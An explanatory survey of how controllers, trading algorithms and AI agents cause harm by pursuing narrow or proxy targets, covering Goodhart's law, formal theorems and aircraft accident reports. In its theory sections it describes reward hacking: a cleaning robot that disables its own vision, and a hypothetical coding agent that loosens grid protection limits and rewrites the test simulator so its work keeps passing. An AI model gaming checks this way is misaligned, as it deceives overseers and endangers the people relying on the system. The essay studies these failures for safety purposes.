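# Harms from narrow objective optimisation in industrial control and trading systems

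## Controllers, trading algorithms and what their targets leave out

In narrow objective optimisation, an automatic system pursues one measured target and takes little or no account of what else its actions change. Examples include a voltage regulator on a generator, an autopilot holding an airspeed, and a bank's program selling shares at a fixed fraction of the market's trading volume. Such systems usually work well, and engineers like them because they are cheap and predictable. They cause harm when pursuing the target damages something important that the target leaves out.

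### How a controller works

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures something and acts to bring it to a desired value. The usual first example is the household thermostat, which *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, uses to introduce the field. Someone picks a set-point, the value the controller has to hold, say 20 °C. A sensor reads the room at 18 °C. The controller subtracts the reading from the set-point, gets an error of 2 degrees, and opens the furnace's gas valve. The room warms, and the controller closes the valve once the error is gone. Then heat leaks out through the walls and the cycle starts again. This is a feedback loop because the system's output (heat) changes its later input (the temperature reading).

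Industrial controllers adjust their output more finely than an on-off rule does. An on-off rule responds to a tiny error with the same full output as a large one, so the temperature swings around the set-point. A proportional controller makes its output a multiple of the error, *u* = *Ke*, where *e* is the error, *u* the output and *K* a constant that an engineer chooses. This reduces the swings but often leaves the process slightly off target. Integral action removes the remaining error by making the output grow with the accumulated error. Suppose such a system settled with a constant error *e*₀. After a time *t* the accumulated error would be *e*₀*t*, which keeps growing, so the output would keep growing too and the system would not have settled. It can therefore settle only if *e*₀ = 0. Until then, a controller with integral action keeps increasing its output until the error is gone or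 the valve is wide open.

Many controllers add a third term, which projects the error a short way into the future along a straight line. The combination, called proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, is by far the most common controller in industry. Its terms depend only on the present, past and projected error, so it doesn't account for gas consumption. If somebody leaves a window open in January, the thermostat will keep the heating on as heat escapes outside, even though nothing is faulty.

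### The same loop in a market

Most exchanges match buyers with sellers through an order book, a running list of outstanding orders arranged by price. A limit order specifies a price and waits in the book, while a market order trades immediately at the best price available there. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) describes limit orders as providing liquidity and market orders as removing it. Liquidity is the amount that traders can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) describes a common measure of liquidity called the spread, which is the gap between the highest price a buyer is offering and the lowest a seller will accept.

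In a hypothetical order book, 100 shares are on offer at €10.00, 200 at €10.01 and 300 at €10.02. A fund sends one market order for 500 shares. It buys the first 100 at €10.00, the next 200 at €10.01 and the last 200 at €10.02, for a total of €5,006. The lowest offer is now two cents higher than before. This price change, caused by the fund's own trading, is called market impact.

An execution algorithm is a program that splits a large order into small ones and sends them to market by a rule. Here it might buy 100 shares a minute for five minutes. If sellers post new offers at €10.00 between the orders, the fund pays €5,000 and saves €6. If nobody does, the small orders fill at the same rising prices as the single large one and the fund still pays €5,006, so splitting helps only when the book refills. *FX execution algorithms and market functioning* (2020), a report on currency trading from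 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, argues that as more traders across a whole market split their orders, the visible size of the book matters less and the speed of refilling matters more.

The report's worked example is a sale of 60 million dollars for yen over 60 minutes, or roughly a million a minute. At each step, perhaps once a second, the program compares what it has sold with the schedule. If it is ahead, it may do nothing. If it is on time, it posts small offers and waits for a buyer. If it is far behind, it sells immediately at the best price any buyer is showing. The program works like a thermostat, with the schedule as the set-point, the shortfall as the error, and a more aggressive order as the corrective action.

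A percent-of-volume algorithm paces its trades by market volume rather than by time. Its target is a share of trading, say 10%, so it sells faster when turnover rises, and its own sales are part of that turnover. BIS gives the example of fifteen such programs running at once, each with a 10% target. If all fifteen are selling, their targets add up to 150% of the volume. They cannot all meet their targets, so programs that fall short sell faster, which raises the volume that the others measure. BIS names a program of this type, with a 9% target, as a key driver of the US stock market crash of May 2010. The same rule applied to a purchase would support a falling price.

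In February 2026, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, issued a briefing on algorithmic trading (ESMA, 2026). The briefing defines a trading strategy as decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective, such as market making or execution, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS.

### Side effects and proxies

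A side effect, such as the heated street, is a change that a system causes by pursuing a target that does not account for that change. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. They argue that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" to the rest. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but nobody can list in advance everything the robot might damage. Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves and disruptions tend to undo that.

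*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) defines regulation by a "good set", the collection of states that count as success. Something is a good regulator if it and its environment together have some group of states, all inside the good set, that they never leave once they are in it. For the paper's thermostat, the good set is every state of the environment with a temperature between 19 °C and 25 °C, including those where the window is open and the gas bill is ruinous. Whoever is judging the device chooses the good set, so a controller can meet its specification perfectly and still be disastrous by another standard.

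The other half of the problem is that the system usually optimises a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what its designers want. A family wants a comfortable house, for example, but the thermostat measures only the air temperature at one spot in the hall. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and disables its own vision. They note that a system may need to be quite sophisticated to do this dangerously, whereas side effects require only a complicated environment. An ordinary thermostat could satisfy its rule by warming the sensor instead of the room, but it has no way to find this solution.

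Safeguards have narrow targets too. A protective trip automatically disconnects a piece of equipment when a reading crosses a limit, in order to protect that equipment. In finance, a circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. Individual firms have their own versions, called "kill switches", and BIS warns that if many are triggered together, the sudden withdrawal of liquidity may cause the sharp price move that each was meant to avoid.

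### Is a thermostat an optimiser?

A thermostat is not an optimiser under the strict definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which requires a system to search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A thermostat has a target inside it but does not search.

The looser sense is based on observed behaviour. In Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization*, an optimising system is one that tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed. A ball in a valley is a weak example. A ball with a robot that lifts it over obstacles is a stronger one, because the system withstands many more kinds of disturbance. A house with a working thermostat falls somewhere in between. If an open door lets the temperature drop,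 the system brings it back up. Flint applies the term to the whole house, including the furnace, and would drop the question of which part is "the optimiser". *Defining optimization*, a wiki page by researchers working on the problem, says that no accepted formal definition exists, but it allows even very simple systems of this kind to count.

The loose sense of "optimisation" is useful here because the harm comes from a system's persistent push towards a target, whether or not it searches for ways to reach it. In this sense, a regulator that drives an error to zero is minimising that error. But the loose sense covers both thermostats and AI agents, so these systems still need to be distinguished, and three questions capture most of the differences.

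### Three questions

*Does the system predict anything other than the quantity it controls?* A thermostat does not, but some execution algorithms do to a small extent. The type that BIS calls implementation shortfall, for example, uses a statistical model of its own market impact. Asking only whether a system has a model is too weak a test. In 1970 the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claimed that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Virgo and colleagues point out that the original theorem establishes this only for regulators without needless complexity. They prove instead that an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates from its sensors, but the model may be trivial.

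Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* distinguishes processes that try many options and keep the best from processes that get one path through the world and steer along it, as a thermostat does. A chess program also steers, since it plays each real game once, but it chooses its moves by searching through possible ones on an internal board. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* draws a similar line between acting on the world directly and searching within a model of it. A system can also use a model without comparing options. Demski's guided missile, for example, may track its target with a simple model of the world and still follow a formula, with no search. A system that searches may choose a destructive shortcut because it is slightly better for the task, while a thermostat damages only what lies along the single path its rule produces.

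A system that can predict a harm may still have an objective that gives the harm no weight. This problem does not arise for a thermostat, which cannot predict harms. An implementation shortfall algorithm counts its own price impact, because the user pays for it, but not the losses of other traders. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper. They call it a mistake when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, and misalignment when a system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to deal fairly well with mistakes, and they treat misalignment as a separate problem that needs its own defences.

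A simple optimiser pushes a measured quantity toward a target by a fixed or narrowly learned rule, without a general model of the world. A capable planner predicts the results of many possible actions across a wide range of situations and chooses among them. Many real systems fall between the two. A chess program searches deeply but models only chess, and the better execution algorithms forecast only one side effect.

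The three questions don't cover harm that can't be attributed to a single system. Shah and colleagues classify such harm as a structural risk, meaning that it arises from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems and that changing any one of them would not have prevented it. The fifteen percent-of-volume programs may be an example, as may the Iberian blackout of 2025, in which many devices were acting on local voltage readings.

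### Harm from a target, and three other failures

An automatic system can also do damage for reasons that have nothing to do with a narrow target. One thermostat will do for all four cases, each invented:

- Narrow target: a log fire keeps the hall at 20 °C, so the furnace stays off and the pipes in the attic freeze.
- Bug, where the program does something other than what its designers specified: a sign error in the code makes the furnace run when the house is too warm.
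- False measurement: the sensor sticks at 15 °C and the furnace never stops.
- Human error, faithfully executed: somebody types 30 instead of 20, and the house reaches 30.

As a rough test, the target is to blame if the pipes would still freeze with the code corrected, the sensor repaired and the instruction checked. The log fire is a close call because the sensor seems to be at fault, but it gave an accurate reading of the wrong room. Somebody chose the target, so it is fair to call every case human error when assigning responsibility. The remedies still differ, because a confirmation box would catch the mistyped 30 but would not protect the attic.

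The distinction has some practical importance in finance. Pre-trade controls are automatic checks on an order before it reaches the exchange. Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* describes their purpose as preventing erroneous orders and system malfunctions that could make a market disorderly. Those are roughly human error and bugs, and a correctly entered order from a program that works as designed appears to be neither.

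Real accidents often combine the categories. In the stuck sensor example, the false reading causes the initial error, but the furnace runs all night because the rule doesn't include gas burned or hours elapsed. Calling this a sensor fault is accurate but omits the rule's part in the accident.

How well anyone can separate such a mixture of causes depends on the evidence. Accident investigators with recorders, plant logs and access to staff can reconstruct a single event almost second by second, but they cannot rerun it with a different controller. Researchers with trading records can compare many more events, but often cannot tell which program placed an order or why. BIS found it hard to establish the role of execution algorithms in sudden currency crashes because it lacked data. In a simulation, researchers can rerun an event with one rule changed and everything else held fixed, but the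 simulation includes only what the modeller put into it. Theorists can prove that damage must follow from certain assumptions, but somebody still has to check whether a given plant or market meets them.

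## Theory: when pursuing a partial target does damage

Leaving something out of a target is often harmless. A thermostat doesn't take the price of gas into account, but most households find the resulting bill acceptable. Theorists have tried to establish when an omission must cause harm and, more recently, how much a designer would need to specify to prevent it.

### Taking from whatever the target omits

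Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who can change the world only by giving a robot an objective. They describe the world by *L* numerical attributes, and the person wants each to be higher. In their example of a system that ranks online content, the four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The robot's proxy objective includes only *J* of the attributes, where *J* < *L*.

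In the model, the person's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited and every attribute uses some, so once they run out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot keeps improving the proxy until the proxy reaches its highest possible value, or forever if there is none.

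Suppose a plant has twelve maintenance crews and assigns *a* to the boiler, *b* to the turbine and *c* to the fire pumps. The true value of this assignment is √*a* + √*b* + √*c*, so each extra crew on a job adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only the boiler and the turbine.

| Crews (*a*, *b*, *c*) | Proxy, √*a* + √*b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 8) | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4.00 | 6.00 |
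| (6, 6, 0) | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The proxy rises at both steps, but the true value rises at the first and falls at the second, ending below where it started. A check after the first step would have shown improvement in both.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's adjustments settle, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If any crews were left on the fire pumps, the robot could still raise the proxy by moving one to the boiler, so it would not have settled. They add that this result is not necessarily bad. If the plant had started with all twelve crews on the pumps, worth 3.46, moving to (6, 6, 0) would have been an improvement.

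Their second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee loss. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it is compact.) The second is that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level. The plant's loss is limited because the number of fire-pump crews cannot fall below zero, but a trading firm's balance can fall far below zero.

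The turning point depends on what the paper calls sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute. At (2, 2, 8), sensitivity is about 0.35 for the boiler and 0.18 for the pumps, so moving crews off the pumps helps. At (4, 4, 4), sensitivity is 0.25 for all three jobs. Beyond that point, the optimiser moves crews from jobs where they are worth more to jobs where they are worth less.

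The paper considers two remedies. The first is a robot that leaves unmentioned attributes unchanged, which can't cause this kind of loss. In the plant, it would achieve nothing, because it would keep eight crews on the pumps and the other four crews are already split in the best way. The second is for the person to check regularly and change the proxy or switch the robot off. If the proxy always contains the most sensitive attributes, each short stretch of optimisation is a gain, and in the plant the person would stop the robot at (4, 4, 4). This works only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with human reactions. A program that trades every second may be too fast.

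Another difference is that most controllers have a set-point, which the model's robot lacks. A controller set to keep eight crews on production would stop at (4, 4, 4), the best arrangement available, while one set to keep twelve there would move every crew out of the pump house. The theorem applies to a system that always gains by having more of something, so it covers a system with a set-point only while the system has not reached it.

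### Four ways a measure fails

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proxy is accurate about the attributes it includes, but real measures are often noisy or hold only under the conditions in which they were first checked. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four types, which often occur together.

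*Regressional* failure comes from noise. Suppose a trading firm tests a thousand strategies on past prices and adopts the most profitable. The winner was probably both good and lucky. If skill and luck are independent and normally distributed, and skill has three times the variance of luck, then a strategy scoring 8 points above average has an expected skill only 6 points above average. The firm will be disappointed, but it is still better off than if it had picked at random.

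*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign. As the firm raises the score it demands, the correlation between score and skill among the remaining candidates goes to zero, yet their expected skill keeps rising. The outcome is worse when the error has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

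Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case in which large errors occur mainly where the true value is low. At one setting of their formula, demanding a score ten times higher cuts the expected true value about a hundredfold. A trading firm might be in this position if its highest recorded profits came from strategies that conceal a risk of ruin. Whether hard selection does damage or only gives less than expected therefore depends on the distribution of the errors, which users of a measure rarely know. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a forum post on an earlier version of the four-way scheme, objects that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. Noise alone may hurt nobody, so the objection has some force for a study of harm.

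*Extremal* failure occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where the measure worked. Wind speed depends on height, so a company might build taller and taller turbines to catch more wind. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this relationship changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the air nearest the ground, so accurate measurements from lower down could mislead the company. Their other example, a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design limit, also involves a false measurement. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failure to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

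*Causal* failure can occur even when the original relationship was understood correctly, because the optimiser's own action changes that relationship. For example, building many windmills in a windy area slows the wind there. Similarly, a percent-of-volume program's own sales can raise the market volume that sets its pace.

In the *adversarial* type, someone else exploits the measure. Norway's Supreme Court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012) ruled on one such case from the Oslo stock exchange. Timber Hill, an automated trading firm, ran a program that continually offered to buy and sell certain thinly traded shares and earned the difference between its two prices. After any trade, however small, the program moved both prices. Two day traders independently noticed this. Each would buy a large block of shares, push the program's prices up with a series of small purchases, and sell the block back at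 the higher price, often within minutes.

Prosecutors charged the two with 72 instances of market manipulation between November 2007 and March 2008, with gross gains of about 400,000 kroner. On one day the price swings were so large that the exchange paused trading in a share. The court said the opportunity came mainly from the robot's programming, and also from the shortage of other traders in these shares. It found that the conduct fitted the wording of the ban on market manipulation, but upheld the acquittals. In effect the robot treated any trade as a sign of demand, which is reasonable until someone trades just to move the price. The judgment doesn't settle whether Timber Hill's programmers intended this rule, so a bug may partly explain the case.

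Power markets can be exploited in similar ways. *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) approved a settlement between FERC, the US energy regulator, and a JPMorgan subsidiary. According to *FERC Approves Enforcement Settlement Regarding California Bidding Practices*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the subsidiary submitted uneconomic bids for expensive power plants. It expected the bids to lead California's grid operator to call on the plants anyway, on terms that qualified them for payments covering their costs. JPMorgan agreed to pay $410 million in penalties and returned profits. It admitted the bidding but did not admit breaking the rules.

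Several systems can also cause a failure together without any of them exploiting the others. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) models agents that share a goal but can each see only their own variable. The outcome improves as the total of these variables rises, then turns sharply negative once the total crosses a threshold. With a threshold of 10, three agents at 3 each produce a benefit of 9. Moving to 4 looks like a further improvement to each agent, but if all three do so, the total reaches 12 and the result is −12. One agent moving to 4 alone would not have crossed the threshold.

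### How much would a designer have to specify?

A small error in a target can have large effects. In the central example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward *M* for reaching its real goal, then must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn *M* again. The proxy reward is correct except that it also gives *M*/20 for each step spent in a useful intermediate state. If *M* is 100 and a full round takes 1,000 steps, pursuing the real goal earns an average of 0.1 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so an agent that maximises average reward stays there.

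A designer who noticed this could correct it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a proxy would have to contain to be safe from the start. They study consequentialist objectives, which score an agent only on outcomes, such as a reward for curing cancer. Training a system to imitate human doctors falls outside this category because it scores the actions themselves. Outcome-based objectives are attractive because the designer doesn't need to know how to achieve the result, but the agent may then achieve it by extreme means.

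In their model, the designer's true reward *r* gives every outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer fixes a proxy reward *r̂* before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and follows the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The contemporary value, *V*₀, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes. The primordial value, *V̄*, is the average true reward when a fully capable agent optimises the best target that is unrelated to those wishes, and σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. The analyst picks a safety threshold *V*† between *V̄* + σ̄/2 and *V*₀, and any average performance below it counts as catastrophic. This definition can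 include mild harm, because a threshold set at *V*₀ makes even a slight deterioration a catastrophe.

Theorem 1 gives a minimum amount of information. For an agent that optimises the proxy to reach an average true reward of at least *V*†, the proxy must satisfy

I(*r*; *r̂*) ≥ (1/*p*) × D(*V*† ‖ *V̄* + σ̄/2)

- I(*r*; *r̂*) is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, the number of bits the proxy carries about what the designer wants. A designer who sends the agent a message of fixed length needs at least this many bits.
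- *p* measures attainability. For any exact outcome, take the chance that a capable agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over possible environments. *p* is the highest such chance for any outcome.
- D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two biased coins are. For coins that land heads with probabilities *x* and *y*, it equals *x* log₂(*x*/*y*) + (1 − *x*) log₂((1 − *x*)/(1 − *y*)).

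The theorem also requires the true rewards of different outcomes to be independent, identically distributed, and unrelated to what the environment makes possible.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and *V̄* + σ̄/2 is 0.01. Then D is 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99), or about 2.33 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.33 billion bits. That is only 291 megabytes, but those bits must carry information about the designer's preferences. Someone who says which of two outcomes is better conveys at most one bit, so one person giving an answer every second would need about 74 years. A thousand people could do it in a month. If *p* is one in 10¹⁵, a thousand people would need about 74,000 years.

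The factor 1/*p* appears because the designer has to write the proxy without knowing which outcomes will be possible. Ranking one safe outcome first doesn't help much if it is unattainable, because the agent will go down the ranking until it finds an outcome it can reach. The designer therefore has to plan for many cases. In the paper's simplest case, every outcome gets one of 1/*p* labels at random, and only outcomes with one hidden label are attainable. To be safe on average, the designer has to place safe outcomes at the top for enough of the labels, and has to do so separately for each one.

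Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement would be enormous for a coding agent. Each outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem is about the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to write that outcome down. For D alone to reach a terabyte with the threshold at 0.5, the 0.01 in the example would have to be replaced by a decimal with trillions of zeros after the point. The argument that the requirement is prohibitive therefore depends mostly on *p* being tiny.

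### Incompetence, competence and the middle

Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, but this is largely a premise. Marklund and colleagues assume a wide gap between *V*₀ and *V̄*, and support it with an informal argument that extreme outcomes are hard to bring about. For example, a humanoid robot run by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot pursuing a random target would rearrange the world to suit it, which would probably be a disaster for everyone else.

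The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent that made random changes would do little harm, because writing a change that the utility would accept takes skill. A highly capable agent optimises a proxy that rewards few outages and code that passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective trips, so the agent loosens the limits at which equipment disconnects. It then rewrites the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The outage count stays low while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. As with the robot and the vase, the utility could forbid only the tricks it had thought of.

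The premise about incompetence suits this thought experiment better than it suits much industrial equipment. Nobody has to approve a valve controller's next move, and even random commands to a refinery's valves could start a fire. An ordinary controller also isn't uninformed in the paper's sense, because engineers chose its rule for a particular plant. The theorem therefore doesn't show that simple optimisers are safe.

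Theorem 3 (Goldilocks' Law) concerns agents between these extremes. The agent now balances expected proxy reward against a penalty for departing from a default, which is a random choice among the best uninformed policies. A number λ, the optimisation pressure, sets how heavily the proxy counts, and at λ = 0 the agent keeps to the default. According to the theorem, however few bits the designer can send, some proxy and some positive λ together do better than *V*₀, provided the default policies are not always equally good in the real environment. When they differ, even a very noisy signal about which are better is worth following with low optimisation pressure.

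In an invented case, an agent chooses among 100 plans. Fifty have proxy reward 0 and true value 0.4, and 49 have proxy reward 1 and true value 0.6. The last plan exploits a loophole, with proxy reward 2 and true value 0. Choosing at random gives an average true value of 0.49. The paper's formula multiplies each plan's probability by *e* to the power of λ times its proxy reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. At λ = 1, the agent mostly shifts from the plans worth 0.4 to those worth 0.6, and the average rises to 0.52. At λ = 5, it chooses the loophole three times out of four, and the average drops to 0.15.

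The rise and fall resemble those of the maintenance crews, but the decline here comes from finding a rare loophole, whereas in the plant it came from draining a shared resource. Researchers have also looked for the pattern in experiments that vary capability. Theorem 3 establishes only that a good combination exists. It gives no way to find λ beforehand, and the gain may be tiny. In practice, developers approximate such a combination by stopping training early or by keeping a trained model close to an earlier version.

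### Do neighbouring outcomes have unrelated rewards?

Theorem 1 relies mainly on the assumption that rewards are independent across outcomes. Under this assumption, a designer who marks one city-wide blackout as terrible gives the agent no information about a blackout that starts a second later. Real preferences are not independent in this way, and people and machines both generalise from examples.

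Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give a partial answer in Theorem 2. They sort outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same reward, so one example determines the reward of the whole cell. The rewards of different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, except that *p* becomes the highest probability with which a capable agent can reach a given cell. If "the lights stay on" were a single cell that a capable agent could reach 90% of the time, the earlier example would need 2.6 bits instead of 2.33 billion.

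They argue that the relief is unlikely to be so large, because similar outcomes in a deterministic environment should be about equally attainable. If the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, the cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it, and the bound does not change.

That assumption is as extreme as the one it replaces. Suppose instead that a cell contains a billion outcomes, each independently attainable with a probability of one in a billion. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the bound falls to under 4 bits. Power grids seem to fall somewhere in between. An operator who can't reproduce an exact voltage log can usually produce a very similar one, but a failed transformer can rule out many similar outcomes at once.

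The better defence of Marklund and colleagues' conclusion is that the cells may have to be small. "The lights stay on" cannot be one cell, because it includes days when the lights stay on only because the agent has loosened every protective limit. Each such distinction splits a cell, and nobody has counted how many cells a real grid would need, so the bound could be trivial or prohibitive.

The other independence assumption, that what the designer values is unrelated to what the environment allows, is doubtful for engineered systems. Engineers build power plants so that good outcomes are easy to reach. This should reduce how much a designer needs to specify, at least while the agent stays within the range the plant was built for.

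### From a theorem to a frequency

None of these results predicts how many controllers or trading programs will cause harm in a year. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe where optimisation ends if it continues indefinitely, but not how long that takes. Marklund and colleagues' bound applies to an average over the environments and preferences their model allows, and nobody knows how closely these resemble real power grids and stock exchanges. Both results assume a fixed target, but real operators change set-points, switch machines off and rewrite rules after near misses. How often they do this in time is an empirical question.

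The results also assume that the agent maximises its proxy. Marklund and colleagues note that many AI systems stop learning before deployment and do not explicitly optimise an outcome-based objective afterwards. They leave the question of when such systems are safe to future work. Researchers also disagree about whether highly capable systems would consistently pursue a single target. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) surveys the research on Goodhart's law, including Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, and observes that none of it directly addresses which models would be informative about the most extreme harms.

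To estimate how often pursuing a partial target does damage, someone would have to count the systems that meet a theorem's conditions and record how many did damage before a person intervened. As a smaller step, Majka and El-Mhamdi ask for a study of how common heavy-tailed proxies are in real applications.

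## Accident reports on single controllers in aircraft and plants

In three Boeing 737 crashes that killed 355 people in total, an automatic system acted on a false reading from one sensor while a second sensor of the same kind was working correctly. These are the best-documented cases of harm from a single controller because they have flight recorder data and were the subject of long official investigations. They are imperfect examples of harm from a narrow objective, because each began with a false measurement. The evidence from process plants and factory robots has different weaknesses.

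### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018. All 189 people on board died, according to the Aviation Safety Network, an accident database. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, and 157 people died. Both aircraft were nearly new 737 MAX 8s with a control program called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

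The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward. When the nose is high, they add lift ahead of the centre of gravity, so the nose rises more easily than a pilot used to older 737s would expect. Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like its predecessors in this situation, according to *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019). According to Code7700, a pilot's website, this helped persuade the US regulator to certify the MAX as a version of the existing 737.

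MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. A vane on each side of the nose measures the angle, but MCAS used only one vane on any flight. If the reading passed a threshold while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. Pilots use the same surface to trim the aircraft, balancing it so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the control column.

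A single MCAS command could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's early design allowed only 0.6 degrees, but its engineers raised the limit when they extended MCAS to low speeds. MCAS stops once the nose has dropped far enough to bring the vane's angle-of-attack reading back under the threshold, but if the vane is stuck at a high value, the reading stays high however far the nose drops.

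MCAS could give only one command per episode, but it reset when a pilot used the electric trim switches. Five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS checked the reading again and, if it was still high, gave another command. Boeing had assumed that pilots would fully trim out each movement, so that every command would start from a balanced aircraft. If they trimmed out only part of a movement, the commands added up, because MCAS did not account for the stabiliser's current position.

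The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) shows how this happened on flight 302. Shortly after take-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right vane never read more than about 15. The first MCAS command moved the stabiliser from 4.6 to 2.1 units in nine seconds (a lower number pushes the nose further down). The pilots trimmed back to only 2.4. Five seconds later MCAS acted again and moved the stabiliser to 0.4. The crew then trimmed part of the way back and switched off the electric motors that drive the stabiliser, so a third command had no effect.

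The crew could not restore the balance by hand. A little over two minutes later, two short electric trim inputs moved the stabiliser from 2.1 to 2.3, which shows that the motors were on again. Five seconds after that, MCAS moved it to 1.0 and the aircraft dived. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines stayed at take-off thrust throughout and that the crew eventually could not counter the nose-down movement.

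On the Lion Air flight, the left vane read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, according to Code7700's *Case Study Lion Air 610*. MCAS started when the crew retracted the flaps, stopped when they extended them, and resumed when they retracted them again. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain trimmed back repeatedly and kept the aircraft flying, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back less each time. The aircraft dived into the sea soon afterwards.

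MCAS's rule did not include the aircraft's height above the ground, the reading from the other vane or the total effect of its own commands. It also did not treat repeated opposition from the pilots as a sign that something was wrong. A correct vane reading would have prevented both crashes, because the true angle of attack was ordinary and MCAS would have stayed inactive. But it would not have removed the reset that let MCAS activate again or limited the total effect of its commands, so another faulty vane could have caused the same problem.

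### Turkish Airlines flight 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Istanbul crashed in a field about 1.5 kilometres short of the runway at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nine of the 135 people on board died, including all three pilots. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) reconstructs the flight.

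For most of an approach, the aircraft's autothrottle adjusts engine thrust to hold a target airspeed, in this case 144 knots. Just before touchdown, it switches to "retard flare" mode, which reduces the engines to idle regardless of speed. It normally switches only when the radio altimeter measures a height below 27 feet and the flaps are extended to at least a certain position.

The left radio altimeter read −8 feet when the aircraft was at about 2,000 feet. The altimeter's own checks accepted the value, so the autothrottle did not switch to the right altimeter, which was correct. Because of the false reading and the extended flaps, the autothrottle reduced the engines to idle.

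The autopilot, meanwhile, was using the right-hand altimeter and following the glide path, the ideal line of descent to the runway. As the aircraft slowed, its wings produced less lift, and the autopilot raised the nose to compensate. *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010) describes the two systems as diverging. On a smaller scale, this resembles the interactions between controllers that can spread a blackout across a power grid.

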